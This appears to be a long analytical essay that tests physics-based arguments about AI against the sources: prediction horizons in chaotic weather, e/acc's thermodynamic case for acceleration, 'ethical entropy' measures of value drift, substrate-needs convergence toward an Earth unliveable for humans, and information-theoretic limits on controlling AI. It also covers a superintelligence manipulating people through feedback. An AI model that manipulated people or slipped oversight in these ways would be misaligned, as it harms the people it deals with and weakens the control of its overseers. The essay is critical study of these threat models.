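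The AI models are still chaotic, though most of them lack the especially fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is partly why the models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast features of the weather, so a model learns their average effect on large features without their rapidly growing errors. The researchers compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, the growth of tiny errors became more like that in physics-based models, but the time forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, so some of its extra error may come from the model itself. However, the researchers found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere. AI systems trained on all its scales made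 forecasts about seven times worse than those trained on only the large, slow part.

Chen and colleagues found that four newer AI models, which each produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of errors. Their evidence is limited because it covers a single five-day period in June 2021, and at scales of about 400 kilometres only one of the four models started with errors small enough to test this.

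Beyond two weeks, the best results come from forecasting less detail. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model that predicts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matches the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports that a model trained on 10,000 years of simulated weather, which jumps to the target date in a single step, has similar skill to ECMWF's long-range system. So forecasts can still be useful more than ten days ahead, but nobody uses them to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

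### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In later simulations, the limit has ranged from about 15 days to a little over 20.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged it by working backward from weather that had already happened. They ran GraphCast, an AI model, from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given date and compared its forecast with what followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated this many times. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the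 atmosphere.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The error ten days ahead fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the dates they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts passed a common test of usefulness for 27.5 days, and some detectable skill lasted until day 33.

The method needs to know the outcome, so, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, these are not ordinary forecasts. A more basic problem is that the procedure has millions of numbers to adjust, so it could find a starting state that compensates for GraphCast's own faults instead of one closer to the truth. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. A more accurate starting state should help any good model, but Pangu-Weather's error four days ahead fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some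 of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) follows this up by also testing what happens when the starting state is left alone and GraphCast itself is adjusted to fit each ten-day period. That cut the error by 76 per cent, against 79 per cent for adjusting the starting state. Since either change reduces the error by almost the same amount, the reduction can't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault. Adjusting the model differently for each day cut the error by 87 per cent, but with so much freedom the model may simply be overfitting. Vonich and Hakim now say these results make their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

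The two-week limit is therefore open to question, but nobody has shown how to beat it in a real forecast. Even if the true limit is 30 days, a detailed forecast for next year will still be impossible.

### Steering a chaotic system

Most people who depend on the weather don't need a detailed forecast for next year. A farmer can't know whether hail will fall on a particular day next July, but an insurer with good records can work out how often hail falls in July and sell the farmer a policy. Heninger and Johnson note that relying on statistics fails for some systems, because the statistics can also shift unpredictably.

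Another option is to intervene. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also means that small pushes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use such pushes to hold a chaotic system in a chosen pattern.

Guinn's equation is simple enough to show how this works. At x = −0.9663, squaring and subtracting 1.9 gives the same number again, so in principle x could stay there for ever. In practice each step multiplies any small deviation by about −1.93, and x soon wanders off. Now suppose a controller can measure x to within 0.001 and nudge it slightly every second. It waits until x happens to pass very close to −0.9663, which may take a quarter of an hour or so, and from then on applies

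new x = x² − 1.9 + 1.93 × (measured x + 0.9663).

The last term cancels almost all the growth in the deviation. The remaining deviation comes mainly from measurement error, and x stays within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the controller runs. The nudges never exceed 0.006, although x would otherwise range over more than three units. An equally accurate measurement supports a forecast of only about a dozen seconds. The controller doesn't need a longer forecast, because it measures again every second, before the error has had time to grow.

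Engineers also use fast feedback to hold the turbulent, unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors. But this kind of control works only if the controller knows how the system responds to a push, acts faster than errors grow, and never stops. If the nudges in the example stopped, x would escape within about ten seconds. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* added that other agents with their own feedback could cancel a small intervention before it had much effect. Nobody can measure or push the atmosphere well enough to steer it this way, and a superintelligence would need physical equipment as well as intelligence to do it.

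### How much a longer forecast is worth

Guinn treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and infers that superintelligent machines may be only "marginally better" than people. Even if the definition is right, the horizon formula applies only to chaotic systems. Many valuable tasks, such as finding a mathematical proof or a flaw in a cipher, don't involve forecasting such systems. Guinn adds that searching further ahead in chess also brings diminishing returns, but today's chess programs still beat every human.

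A small lead can also give a large advantage over a rival. Guinn accepts this, and gives the example of a machine that dominates trading because it predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its competitors. By the same paper's estimate, a chess player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70 per cent of games. The logarithm determines how much further ahead a better-informed forecaster can see, but not how much advantage that gives.

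*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018) uses an economic model to study when long-range forecasts matter. In the model, a decision-maker tries to keep up with changing conditions, receives new forecasts in every period, and pays more for sudden changes of course than for gradual ones. If changing course were free, the decision-maker would need only a forecast one step ahead. Millner and Heyen found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy even when changes are expensive. Their result depends on being able to adjust, so it doesn't apply to a farmer who has to commit to a crop in spring and needs to know about the summer.

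Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, since a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond. It probably couldn't predict a person's exact thoughts a week ahead. But a manipulator can watch each reaction and adjust the next sentence, much as the controller adjusts x, and human con artists do this without any theory of the brain. Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos could make it far harder, perhaps impossible, to copy a brain on a computer. That would be true if the copy had to think exactly what the original would have thought. But a copy that only had to be as capable as the original could think different thoughts, just as a simulated storm can be realistic without matching any real storm.

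The prediction horizon is a serious obstacle to a plan that has to succeed months later without correction, if the plan depends on the weather on a particular day or on what one person happens to be thinking. More intelligence would not make such a plan reliable, but it might help find one that depends on neither.

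## Thermodynamics as a reason to accelerate AI

The arguments so far have used physics to predict what AI can or cannot do. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, also uses it to argue about what people ought to do. Members of this online movement want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. In July 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which promises a "physics-first view" of the movement's ideas. Its argument is a chain of five steps:

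1. Matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England named this process dissipative adaptation. According to the Notes, it means that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at it.
2. Life, evolution and intelligence are instances of the process, because living things that find more energy can make more copies of themselves.
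3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources in the same way, and capitalism, which directs resources to the useful ones, is a form of intelligence.
4. Greater intelligence finds more energy, so the universe favours futures with more of it. To spread to the stars, intelligence will have to move from biology to machines.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed this up.

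By their own description, the Notes were put together quickly, and they contain no calculations. England's papers are mainly relevant to the first step, and they support a much weaker version of it.

### A process and its reverse

England's theory starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It applies to a system in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that their temperature T stays constant. An external drive, such as regular shaking, may also do work on the system. If the system releases heat Q into the bath as it follows a particular path, then

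P(path) / P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT).

The reverse path is the process as it would look in a film played backward, with the drive also running backward. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For everyday objects the ratio is far larger. When friction stops a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at two metres a second, it releases 0.48 joules, or about 1.15 × 10²⁰ kT. The odds against the cloth returning that heat and setting the ball rolling again have some 50 billion billion digits.

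The relation compares a process with its own reverse, not with other things that could have happened. A glass that falls off a table and shatters is overwhelmingly unlikely to reassemble itself, but most glasses on tables don't fall. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point about England's theory. A path that absorbs work may be more likely than its reverse and still be less likely than a different path from the same starting point.

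### Four terms, one of them dissipation

To compare different outcomes, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, divided one version of the Crooks relation by another. For two outcomes A and B of the same starting state, after the same time, this gives

ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(Ω_A/Ω_B) + ln(R_A/R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B).

| Symbol | Meaning | Which outcome it favours |
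|---|---|---|
| Ω | Number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome | The one with more arrangements |
| R | Chance of returning to the start in the same time | The one that returns more easily |
| Ψ | Average heat released on the way, divided by kT | The one that releases more |
| Φ | A measure of how much that heat varies | The one that varies less |

An outcome is more likely if the system can easily return from it, because a low energy barrier speeds up travel in both directions. Perunov and colleagues arranged the terms slightly differently in the version they published in 2016, with closeness to thermal equilibrium first.

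Their simplest model shows how dissipation can favour an outcome. A particle sits in the middle of three valleys, separated by hills that are, say, 10 kT high. The drive makes the left valley and the hill in front of it rise and fall together by 5 kT. The particle is most likely to jump left when that hill is lowest. The valley behind it is then lowest too, so the particle lands 5 kT further down and releases that much heat. It must always climb 10 kT to get back, just as it would from the right-hand valley. At the best moment, a jump to the left is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as one to the right. Averaged over a full cycle, it is 27 times as likely.

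Perunov and colleagues built this model so that the other terms would cancel. In general they don't cancel, and the outcome that releases more heat can easily be the less likely one. Suppose A releases 20 kT on average, with a standard deviation of 6 kT, while B always releases 5 kT. If the heat follows a normal distribution, Φ is half the variance, which is 18 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting Φ from Ψ leaves 2 for A and 5 for B. If the first two terms are equal, B is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely as A, even though A releases four times as much heat on average.

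### What England claims

England's early statements to journalists were bold. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014), he said that the origin of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". The claims in the papers are more careful. Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their equation would be useful at all. Finding the chance of return requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, and someone who knew those rates could simulate the system instead. The exact averages also depend on events too rare to observe. The researchers avoided the second problem by counting only the likely paths, but using the equation still requires knowing the chance of return.

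In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England (2015) called the existence of many equally accessible outcomes a speculative hypothesis to be tested in particular systems. He also warned that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy in the past won't necessarily keep doing so. For example, a wine glass that resonates with a loud note may end up as "a pile of broken shards". Marsh cites a later simulation by England and two colleagues in which the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones.

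Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* describes a more encouraging simulation, in which outside energy boosted some reactions among 25 chemicals. Random starting points led to rare, very energetic states four times as often as expected, though many runs settled into equilibrium. England said that such structure was not guaranteed and that he wasn't necessarily explaining where life came from. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had supervised England's undergraduate research, called any connection with biology "pure and shameless speculations".

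England's more recent work relies on a different principle. In *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, including England, put three small robots, each with two flapping arms, in a ring. The robots could move only by pushing one another. They spent over 99 per cent of their time in 0.1 per cent of the possible arrangements, repeating a few regular "dances". These arrangements had low "rattling", meaning that the flapping disturbed them least randomly. Changing the flapping pattern produced different dances, and adding random arm movements broke the dances up.

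England (2022), in *Self-organized computation in the far-from-equilibrium cell*, explains that driven systems tend to end up where the drive has trouble dislodging them, which can mean dissipating less energy. He adds that the Crooks relation shows that no simple principle of minimum or maximum dissipation has to govern every such system. One could build a thermodynamic argument for a quiet, unchanging society from low rattling as easily as the Notes built their argument for acceleration from dissipative adaptation.

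Even if we accept England's physics, the argument has three gaps. A tendency that holds under certain conditions may not be universal, a tendency does not by itself justify a forecast about AI, and a forecast about AI does not by itself create a duty to accelerate it.

### From a conditional tendency to a universal one

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and tests the e/acc reading of it on increasingly large systems. The smallest is a tree on dark soil inside a barrier that only light and heat can cross. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and eventually into heat. If the tree dies, the same sunlight heats the soil directly, so dissipation gives the living tree no clear advantage.

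This is roughly right, although the balance depends on colour. A dark tree on pale sand would absorb more light than the sand does. A defender could also draw the boundary around the space the leaves occupy, which light would otherwise pass straight through. The leaves would then increase dissipation, but so would a black sheet in the same place.

The critique also considers a seed in good soil, which usually sprouts rather than rots. The critic expects the return term to count against growth, because a whole tree is even less likely to turn back into a seed than a rotten seed is to recover. Either this estimate is wrong or another term outweighs it, and nobody can calculate the terms for a tree well enough to find out which.

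The critique next compares the Earth with Mercury. Each square metre of Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight as one on Earth, depending on where Mercury is in its orbit, but Mercury's radius is only 0.38 times Earth's. The total sunlight it receives is therefore between 0.38² × 4.6 = 0.66 and 0.38² × 10.6 = 1.5 times Earth's, and the average over an orbit is almost exactly the same as Earth's. Mercury also reflects less of this light, so it turns about 30 per cent more energy into heat than Earth does, which shows that a planet can dissipate plenty of energy without life. But comparing two planets doesn't test England's equation, which compares two possible futures of one system.

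The Earth and many other parts of the universe meet the theory's conditions, at least approximately, so the theory might apply to a civilisation on a planet. But the universe as a whole doesn't meet them, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it supplies energy. The theory therefore can't show that the universe has a "will".

The critique adds that if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes. By the standard formula for black hole entropy, dropping one kilogram of anything into a black hole three times as massive as the Sun raises total entropy by about 3 × 10⁴⁷ k. Turning the whole kilogram into heat at the present temperature of space would produce about 10³⁹ k, roughly a hundred million times less.

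The critic's figures for bacteria are a little less accurate, though the error doesn't affect the argument. The critic says that bacteria doubling every 20 minutes would need 223 doublings to match the entropy of all the stars, and would then weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The critic is right that this would take about three days. But at 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms each, the bacteria would weigh roughly 10⁵² kilograms, about a tenth of the usual estimate for that matter.

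### From a tendency to a forecast about AI

Even if matter on Earth does tend to dissipate more energy over time, a forecast about AI would also need a reason why the extra dissipation should come from intelligent machines. A 100-megawatt data centre and 100 megawatts of electric heaters release heat at the same rate, so dissipation alone doesn't favour either.

A sunny desert receives roughly 250 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and black paint might make each square metre absorb 75 watts more. Painting about 730 square kilometres would therefore add 55 gigawatts of heat, as much as all the world's data centres gave off in 2025. People build data centres instead because they want what the computers produce.

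The Notes obscure this difficulty by switching from one quantity to another. They first claim that the universe favours matter that converts free energy into entropy, but by the end they claim that civilisations convert it into "utility", which has no term in England's equation. None of the equation's four terms measures consciousness either, which is a problem for the claim that people needn't worry about intelligent but unconscious "zombie" machines because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage.

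Published evidence also indicates that more dissipation doesn't generally make things work better. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) cites England's papers among several on dissipation in living things, and gives three counterexamples. One is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo within cells. In a model based on experiments, it works most efficiently at a fuel concentration of about 3.5 millimolar. With more fuel, it dissipates more energy and becomes less efficient. The other two are models of a body clock and of how cells adapt to a signal, both of which work best at intermediate levels of dissipation.

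Baiesi and Maes also describe a particle pushed along a line of obstacles. By their formula, raising the force from 1 to 10 units increases dissipation by 58 per cent but cuts the particle's speed by five-sixths, because strong pushing traps it behind the obstacles. These examples concern how well something works rather than how likely it is to form, so they don't contradict England's equation, but they count against treating energy use as a measure of progress, as the Notes come close to doing.

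The best evidence for the forecast is historical. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, observes that societies have always used more energy overall as their technology advanced, even when each machine became more efficient. This fits England's picture "at least crudely", but Buchanan answers "Who knows" when asking whether a general principle of thermodynamics is responsible. Someone could reasonably predict from this trend that computing will keep growing, but the prediction would rest on economics.

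### From a forecast to a duty

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The Notes do this when they treat a "thermodynamic bias" as a reason for action. The LessWrong critique replies that high infant mortality was also natural, and people were right to fight it. A reader of the Notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman with cancer because the nutrients in her body should return to the ecosystem.

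The critique also argues that if thermodynamics made the growth of AI as certain as gravity makes the fall of a dropped object, nobody would need to support that growth, and regulators could do no harm. If people can slow or stop it, they still have to decide whether they should.

A defender can answer that people may still affect how soon the future arrives, even if they can't change what it will be. That is consistent, but the defender then needs a reason to think sooner is better. The Notes suggest some reasons: intelligence and consciousness are precious, most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and a civilisation that tries to stand still may collapse. People can hold these views without any thermodynamics, and can also draw the opposite conclusion from them. Someone who thinks consciousness is precious might want to be very sure that machines are conscious before they replace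 people, since, as the critique points out, the best replicator might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

### Chaos, planning and experiments

The Notes also use chaos to oppose regulation. They argue that society is a chaotic system nobody can observe completely, so controlling it accurately from the top is "practically impossible", and that regulators rely on simple first- or second-order models of what their interventions will do. Yet the Notes confidently predict where this same system is heading in the very long run, far beyond any prediction horizon, and call the destination the "technocapital singularity".

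This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its path is not. But the Notes would have to show that growing intelligence is one of the predictable features, and they give no argument for that. Their objection to simple models is also too broad. The controller that held Guinn's chaotic equation near its target used a first-order model, and it succeeded because it took a new measurement every second. Regulators can also revise their rules, though they work much more slowly and know far less about how society will respond. And if nobody can foresee the effects of regulating AI, then probably nobody can foresee the effects of accelerating it either.

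The strongest argument in the Notes is that many people trying different things will find good uses for a new technology faster than a central planner will. Information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy, and a mistake or corruption at the top affects everyone below. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets in 1945.

The Notes support it with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed of adaptation to variety. In its simplest form, a population's average growth rate rises at a rate equal to the variance in its members' growth rates. Suppose half of an economy's firms, by size, grow by 2 per cent a year and the other half by 6 per cent. The average is 4 per cent and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, so the variance is 0.02² = 0.0004. The average therefore rises by 0.04 percentage points a year at first, as the faster firms come to make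 up more of the economy. If every firm grew by 4 per cent, the average would stay the same.

None of this depends on heat or entropy, so it would be just as convincing without Crooks's relation. But Fisher's theorem is about whatever grows fastest, which may not be what benefits people most. Learning from experiments also requires failures to stay small. When a restaurant fails, it closes, and its competitors learn from its mistakes. But if a hundred AI laboratories each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. Supporters of e/acc would presumably say that the real risk is far lower, and only evidence about AI systems could show whether they are right.

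## Claims that physics makes AI drift out of control

The Notes on e/acc use thermodynamics to argue for speeding AI up, while other writers use physics to warn about AI. One argues that AI will drift away from human purposes unless people constantly correct it. Two others argue that the physical needs of machines will eventually make the Earth unliveable for humans, whatever goals the machines start with. Neither argument rests on an actual physical limit on control. Such a limit does exist, and comparing the arguments with it shows what they are missing.

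### A second law for ethics

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, proposes that an AI without continuous correction obeys a law like the second law of thermodynamics. The quantity that rises is "ethical entropy". Suppose an AI might be pursuing any of n goals, and its behaviour suggests that it pursues goal i with probability pᵢ. Its ethical entropy is then

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

This is Shannon entropy with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. According to Fadli, S rises unless someone does "alignment work", such as training the AI with human feedback. If σ is the rate at which entropy appears by itself and γ is the rate of alignment work, then

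dS/dt = σ − γ.

Fadli's main argument is that far more settings of a neural network's parameters produce misaligned behaviour than aligned behaviour, so the random noise in training should carry the network towards misalignment, much as a gas spreads through a room. But training doesn't choose settings at random. Almost every setting also produces a network that can't write a sentence, and training reliably finds the rare ones that can. Whether it finds aligned ones depends mostly on what it rewards.

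Training can lower ethical entropy while making an AI worse. Suppose an AI behaves well half the time and harmfully the other half, so that S is 0.69. If the reward mistakenly favours harmful behaviour, training might raise the harmful share to 99 per cent, and S would fall to 0.06. Fadli counts the exploitation of faulty rewards as a source of ethical entropy, but here it lowers S, so the proposed law fails in one of the cases it was meant to explain.

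Fadli reports that a simulation of a model with 7 billion parameters confirmed the theory. The simulation solved the assumed equation numerically, 20 times without alignment work and 20 times with γ at 20.4, and didn't involve a language model. Entropy rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69 nats in the first case and fell to zero in the second. The equation requires both results, so they aren't evidence that real AI drifts.

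The paper also gives a minimum for the alignment work a model needs, (λ/2) ln N, where N is the number of parameters and λ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in them. For the simulated model, this minimum is 13.6. But the model's entropy rose by only 1.37 nats over 100 units of time, so by the equation above, a γ of about 0.014, a thousandth of the supposed minimum, would have been enough to stop the rise on average.

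### Five kinds of response

A follow-up paper, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), did use real models. It sorts their responses into five categories:

- helpful and aligned
- helpful but misaligned
- an appropriate refusal
- an inappropriate refusal
- off-topic

Fadli trained a small language model on 1,500 human-labelled responses to sort answers into five categories, and it reached 94.2 per cent accuracy. Models from four families (Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) then answered 100 prompts 100 times each. Half the prompts came from a test of truthfulness and half from a collection of harmful requests. Fadli calculated the entropy of the five categories for each prompt. It averaged 0.70 nats for the less-aligned versions of the models and 0.12 nats for the tuned versions, which is 83 per cent lower.

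It is easy to work out what these numbers measure.

| Responses to a prompt | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|
| All helpful and aligned | 0 |
| All helpful but misaligned | 0 |
| 97.5% aligned, 2.5% misaligned | 0.12 |
| 97.5% misaligned, 2.5% aligned | 0.12 |
| Half good answers, half appropriate refusals | 0.69 |
| Equal shares of all five categories | 1.61 |

The maximum score for five categories is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The formula uses only the sizes of the shares, so swapping the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" doesn't change the score. A model that always helps criminals gets the same perfect score as one that always behaves well. A model that is misaligned 97.5 per cent of the time matches the tuned models' average. A model that never misbehaves but sometimes answers and sometimes declines scores about as badly as the less-aligned models.

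Weighting misaligned responses more heavily could fix this, but the Methods section includes no such weighting, and the formula and published code treat all five shares the same way. The classifier confuses aligned and misaligned helpful answers only 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but the entropy formula then discards that distinction. Although Fadli noted in the first paper that zero entropy means perfect alignment only "if that goal is the intended one", the follow-up proposes that regulators set a maximum of 0.2 nats, a test that the model that always helps criminals would pass.

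The experiment shows that the tuned models responded more consistently. This is probably an improvement, since developers tune models to behave well, but the entropy figures alone can't establish that. Fadli had no access to untuned versions of Claude and Gemini and used earlier versions instead, so half of the comparisons aren't between models before and after alignment training.

The evidence for drift over time is weaker still. Fadli gives the less-aligned models a drift rate of about 0.013 nats per interaction over 1,000 simulated interactions. At that rate, entropy would rise by 13 nats, eight times the maximum possible. Fadli assumed the rate was constant, according to the Methods section. In a separate case study of a chatbot, entropy rose by 0.36 nats over 500 interactions, eighteen times slower than the simulated rate.

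The paper also describes an alarm that goes off when entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats between checks of 50 responses each. If all 50 responses are good at one check and one falls into another category at the next, entropy rises by 0.098 nats, about a hundred times the threshold. If all 50 switch from good to harmful, entropy stays at zero, so the alarm does not go off.

### What is left without the law

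Neither paper measures any heat, although Fadli writes that the analogy with thermodynamics is "not merely metaphorical". "Temperature" stands for the amount of noise in the training updates, and the "Boltzmann constant" is a scaling factor that gives the entropy units of energy. A model is also not an isolated system, because it takes in data during training and prompts during use. Ethical entropy is a Shannon entropy, and no law of physics requires Shannon entropy to rise.

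*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) uses a similar analogy but calls it an "Engineering Principle", not a physical law, on the grounds that outside constraints can suppress disorder in an AI, while thermodynamic entropy is irreversible. That distinction isn't quite right, since a refrigerator also lowers the entropy of its contents from outside. The important difference is that disorder in an AI may not tend to rise in the first place.

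Much of this is sensible engineering advice. A model's behaviour can get worse with further training or in unfamiliar situations, so developers should keep testing it after release. They could use Fadli's classifier for this and report the percentage of misaligned responses. If they want a single number in nats, they could measure how far the responses are from a chosen target. With a target of 90 per cent aligned and 10 per cent misaligned, the standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) gives 0.11 nats for a model that is always aligned and 2.30 for one that never is. Somebody has to choose the target, as with any measure of alignment.

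### Machines with needs of their own

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a different argument, which starts from the physical needs of machines. Ellen writes about AI safety and credits the technical reasoning to Landry, a philosopher of design. They call the argument substrate-needs convergence, and it concerns machinery that can make and maintain all its own parts without human help. It has five steps:

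1. Parts wear out, and the machinery replaces them. The replacements are never perfect copies, and the software also changes as it learns, so the population of parts varies over time.
2. Some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help parts like them to last or multiply. Those parts become more common, as in natural selection, even if no machine intends it.
3. Machines need different conditions from living things. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and finished hardware needs neither oxygen nor a mild climate.
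4. Any system of control has to sense what is happening, model it and respond. It can track only a tiny fraction of the machinery's effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them.
5. The environment therefore shifts towards what machines need, until humans can't survive in it.

This argument differs from the more common worry that an AI will seize resources because they are useful for its plans. In it, the AI's goals don't matter, because selection works on effects that nobody planned. Ellen compares this to the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which gets into cats, its next host, by making infected rats less afraid of them. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't detect or stop it.

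*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a later summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, though its author became less sceptical while studying it.

In the comments on Ellen's original post, the most persistent critic accepted that the pressure in the second step is real but doubted that it must overcome everything that opposes it. They pointed out that Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years despite the obvious benefit. Ellen replied that cows and people share most of their biological needs and that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms. She added that the machines' restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a small group that kept expanding could be fatal.

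The critic also suggested giving the machines many redundant safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail at once for something to go wrong. Ellen answered that this works for aircraft because engineers know what has to stay safe, but machines that keep learning would change in ways the original safeguards weren't designed for.

Another commenter questioned the first step. Selection needs variation, and error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as designers want. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If a machine keeps nine copies and uses the majority value, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is about one in 8 trillion. The objection is strong where variation comes from faulty copying of software, but it doesn't cover variation from learning or from worn hardware, which Ellen emphasises. Designers could, however,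 also use codes to protect the part of the software that limits what the machines may learn.

A third objection was that the timescale matters. Ellen cites Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years and gives reasons it would be faster than biological evolution, such as the speed of copying software, but these reasons are not a calculation. A risk can also stay above zero for ever without making disaster certain. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved each century after that, the total would never reach 2 per cent. Ellen and Landry would need to show that better safeguards can't reduce the risk this quickly.

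When the critic asked why control should be impossible for every conceivable mind, Ellen pointed to the fourth step, the "fundamental inequality" that selection works across far more effects than any system can control. This may well be true, but safety only requires keeping certain conditions, such as temperature and air, within limits, as with the heater driven by rule 30. Ellen objected that machines would depend on countless other conditions too, many of them impossible to monitor. But a condition matters to this argument only if it harms people, and machines could look for that harm directly.

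The human body faces a similar problem. Its trillions of cells divide and mutate, and selection favours those that multiply fastest. The body usually keeps such cells in check for decades without tracking every mutation, but it fails often enough that cancer is a leading cause of death. So selection can overcome control, but it doesn't have to do so within any particular time.

Ellen compares the search for safe, self-sufficient AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because it would break a known law. But the fourth step of the argument compares the effects that need controlling with the capacity to control them, without measuring either. The critic thought the argument might show that building such AI is unwise, but not that safety is logically impossible. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be enough reason to restrict AI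 development. That is fair, but showing practical impossibility would take evidence about real machines.

### A bound on what a controller can do

In 2000, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem about control. As an example, the state of a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit. A controller's goal is to be sure of the lamp's state, but it has only one button, which switches the lamp between on and off.

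A controller that can't see the lamp leaves it equally likely to be on or off, whether the controller always presses the button, never presses it or tosses a coin to decide. A controller that can see the lamp presses the button only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off. This uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

Now suppose the controller's sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time. If the controller presses the button whenever the sensor reads "on", the lamp ends up off 90 per cent of the time. The remaining entropy is

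−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The sensor's reading also carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, because it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47.

No strategy can do better. Call the lamp's state X before the controller acts and X′ afterwards, and call the sensor's reading C. The information in the reading is I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C), where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is known. The button only swaps the two states, so it leaves that uncertainty unchanged, and H(X′|C) = H(X|C). Someone who doesn't know the reading can't be less uncertain on average than someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Therefore

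H(X) − H(X′) ≤ I(X;C).

A different button changes the result. If it turns the lamp off whatever state it was in, a controller that sees nothing can remove the whole bit. This is the reset that Landauer analysed. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, allow for such actions with an extra term:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with a sensor removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any action could remove without a sensor, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information from the sensor lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare control without a sensor to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing.

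The bound also applies to chaotic systems. The controller that held Guinn's equation near its target had to correct errors that grew by a factor of 1.93 every second, so it needed at least log₂ 1.93, or about 0.95, bits of new information per second. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), other researchers have since extended the result to goals more general than reducing entropy, and the same approach has helped reduce drag in turbulent flow.

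### What the bound means for overseeing AI

An overseer who can only make fine adjustments to an AI, and knows nothing about what it is doing, can't make its behaviour more predictable. This is a reason to monitor AI systems and study how they work. But overseers can also take blunt actions, such as shutting a system down or restoring an earlier version, which require little or no information about its state.

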